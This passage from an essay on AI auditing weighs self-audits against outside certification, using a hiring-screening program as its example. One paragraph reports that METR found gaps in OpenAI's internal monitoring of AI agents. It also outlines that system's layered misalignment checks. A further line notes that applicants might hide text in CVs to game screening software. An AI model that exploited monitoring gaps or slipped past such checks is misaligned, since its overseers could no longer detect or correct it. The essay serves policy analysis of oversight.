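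Auditors are also scarce, and a sudden legal requirement could worsen the shortage. If new certification bodies hired people who could read a policy but not recognise leaked test data, they might pass 50 of every 100 nonconforming programs. A certificate would then raise the probability of conformity from 50 to about 66 per cent, hardly more than the weak self-audit did. New York's experience suggests the danger is real, since two public bodies read the same 32 companies' audits and reported very different numbers of problems.

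Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. They propose different grades of accreditation and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Such a body would take time to set up, which supports the case for starting with the systems that could do the most harm.

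Companies also worry about confidentiality, since an outside auditor might need to see model weights, security weaknesses or personal data. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, so someone should compare a sample of summaries with the originals.

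Outsiders may also have a conflict of interest. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor, and in the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

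These objections weaken the case for rushing to require certification more than the case for outside scrutiny. None of them makes a company's report about itself more believable. They do mean that a buyer should ask how a certifier works and how often it fails the systems it assesses, rather than trust it just because it is called independent.

### Arrangements short of certification

A company can make a self-audit more credible without paying for full certification. The cheapest step is to publish a report with enough detail for an outsider to judge the work. For the screening program, it should give:

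- the version, the intended purpose and the criteria, with the date on which the company fixed each criterion
- the number of tests, including earlier attempts and failures
- the names or roles of the people who judged the results, and their part in building the program
- the questions the auditors could not answer

The company should also announce the audit before it begins, as medical researchers register a clinical trial before they know the result. It could send its customers the criteria and a completion date. If the date passed without a report, customers would have reason to suspect that the system had failed, so the company would find it harder to hide a bad result. In New York, job applicants can't draw this conclusion from a missing report because they don't know which employers have commissioned an audit.

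Publishing some details may be risky. For example, a full account of how the program detects hidden text in CVs would help applicants who want to cheat. The company could publish a summary and let customers read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. Legislators could make disclosure less of a disadvantage by requiring it of every company, so that the most open company does not face all the criticism.

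An outside expert can also review the self-audit. The expert might read the assurance case and rerun a random fifth of the tests, which would take perhaps a few days. If this exposed half of the 60 false passes, a pass would raise the probability of conformity to 76 per cent instead of 61. The expert should choose which tests to rerun, because the company could otherwise offer only the ones it knows to be sound.

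Outside testers can find problems even in systems that a company has studied closely. In October 2026, the evaluator METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the repairs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the current system as several layers of automated checks, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigations, with people who can intervene before an incident escalates. A short return visit by METR would give outsiders better evidence of whether the repairs work than OpenAI's statement alone.

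Spot checks by a public authority can make the self-audits it never examines more credible. Suppose the authority retests 50 programs picked at random from those whose makers declared a pass, and finds that 15 do not conform. Buyers can then estimate that about 30 per cent of declared passes are false, although with a sample of 50 the true figure could be between about 19 and 44 per cent. The authority needs a complete list to sample from. The EU's database of high-risk systems should provide one, except that it will miss systems whose providers wrongly fail to register. New York has no central collection of audit reports.

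Penalties for false declarations can also help, if companies expect the authority to catch them. Suppose a company would gain €1 million by declaring that a faulty program conforms. If the chance of being caught is 2.5 per cent, only a fine above €40 million would make the declaration unprofitable. If the chance is 10 per cent, a fine above €10 million would be enough. More frequent checks can therefore substitute for larger fines, and they also give honest companies an opportunity to correct mistakes.

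The penalty for knowingly declaring a false pass should be much higher than the penalty for reporting a failure and repairing it. Otherwise a company that finds a fault has the same reason to hide it as New York employers have to hide poor ratios. A large enough difference also makes a declared pass more credible, because a company that knows its program is faulty has more to lose by declaring one.

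### Where a self-audit may be enough

The EU's AI Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own systems, and reserves notified bodies for some biometric systems and regulated products. New York requires an independent auditor for hiring software, but only to check for bias by race and gender. The EU's legislators were more worried that outside assessors lacked relevant experience, at least in an initial phase, while New York's put more weight on impartiality. Both concerns are reasonable, since an incompetent outsider or a biased insider could pass a system that should fail.

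Supporters of outside assurance limit where they call for it. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposal to frontier AI companies, and want especially strong requirements when governments buy systems for uses such as health and defence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concentrate on high-stakes uses and regard a company's own tests as essential. They think a self-audit is enough to guide the engineers on any system, but not to justify public trust in a system that could do serious harm. Neither proposal gives much reason for outside audits of low-risk tools.

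A buyer can estimate when certification is worth its price. In the earlier example, the chance that a program with a pass is nonconforming falls from 39 to 17 per cent when the false-pass rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent. If certification achieved that reduction for €20,000, it would be worth the price if a nonconforming program would cost the supermarket chain more than about €94,000. This assumes that the chain would buy a program that passed either kind of audit.

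If the chain were buying a program that predicts when its freezers will break down, a bad one might cost it €30,000 in spoiled food, and the staff would notice the failure within days. The chain could reasonably accept a detailed self-audit and test the program in a few stores. A bad screening program might also cost the chain only €30,000, in unfilled shifts and poorly chosen staff. But that sum excludes the wages lost by applicants the program wrongly rejects, who may never find out why they were rejected. If the law leaves the choice of audit to the chain and the software company, the applicants have no say in how many false passes are acceptable.
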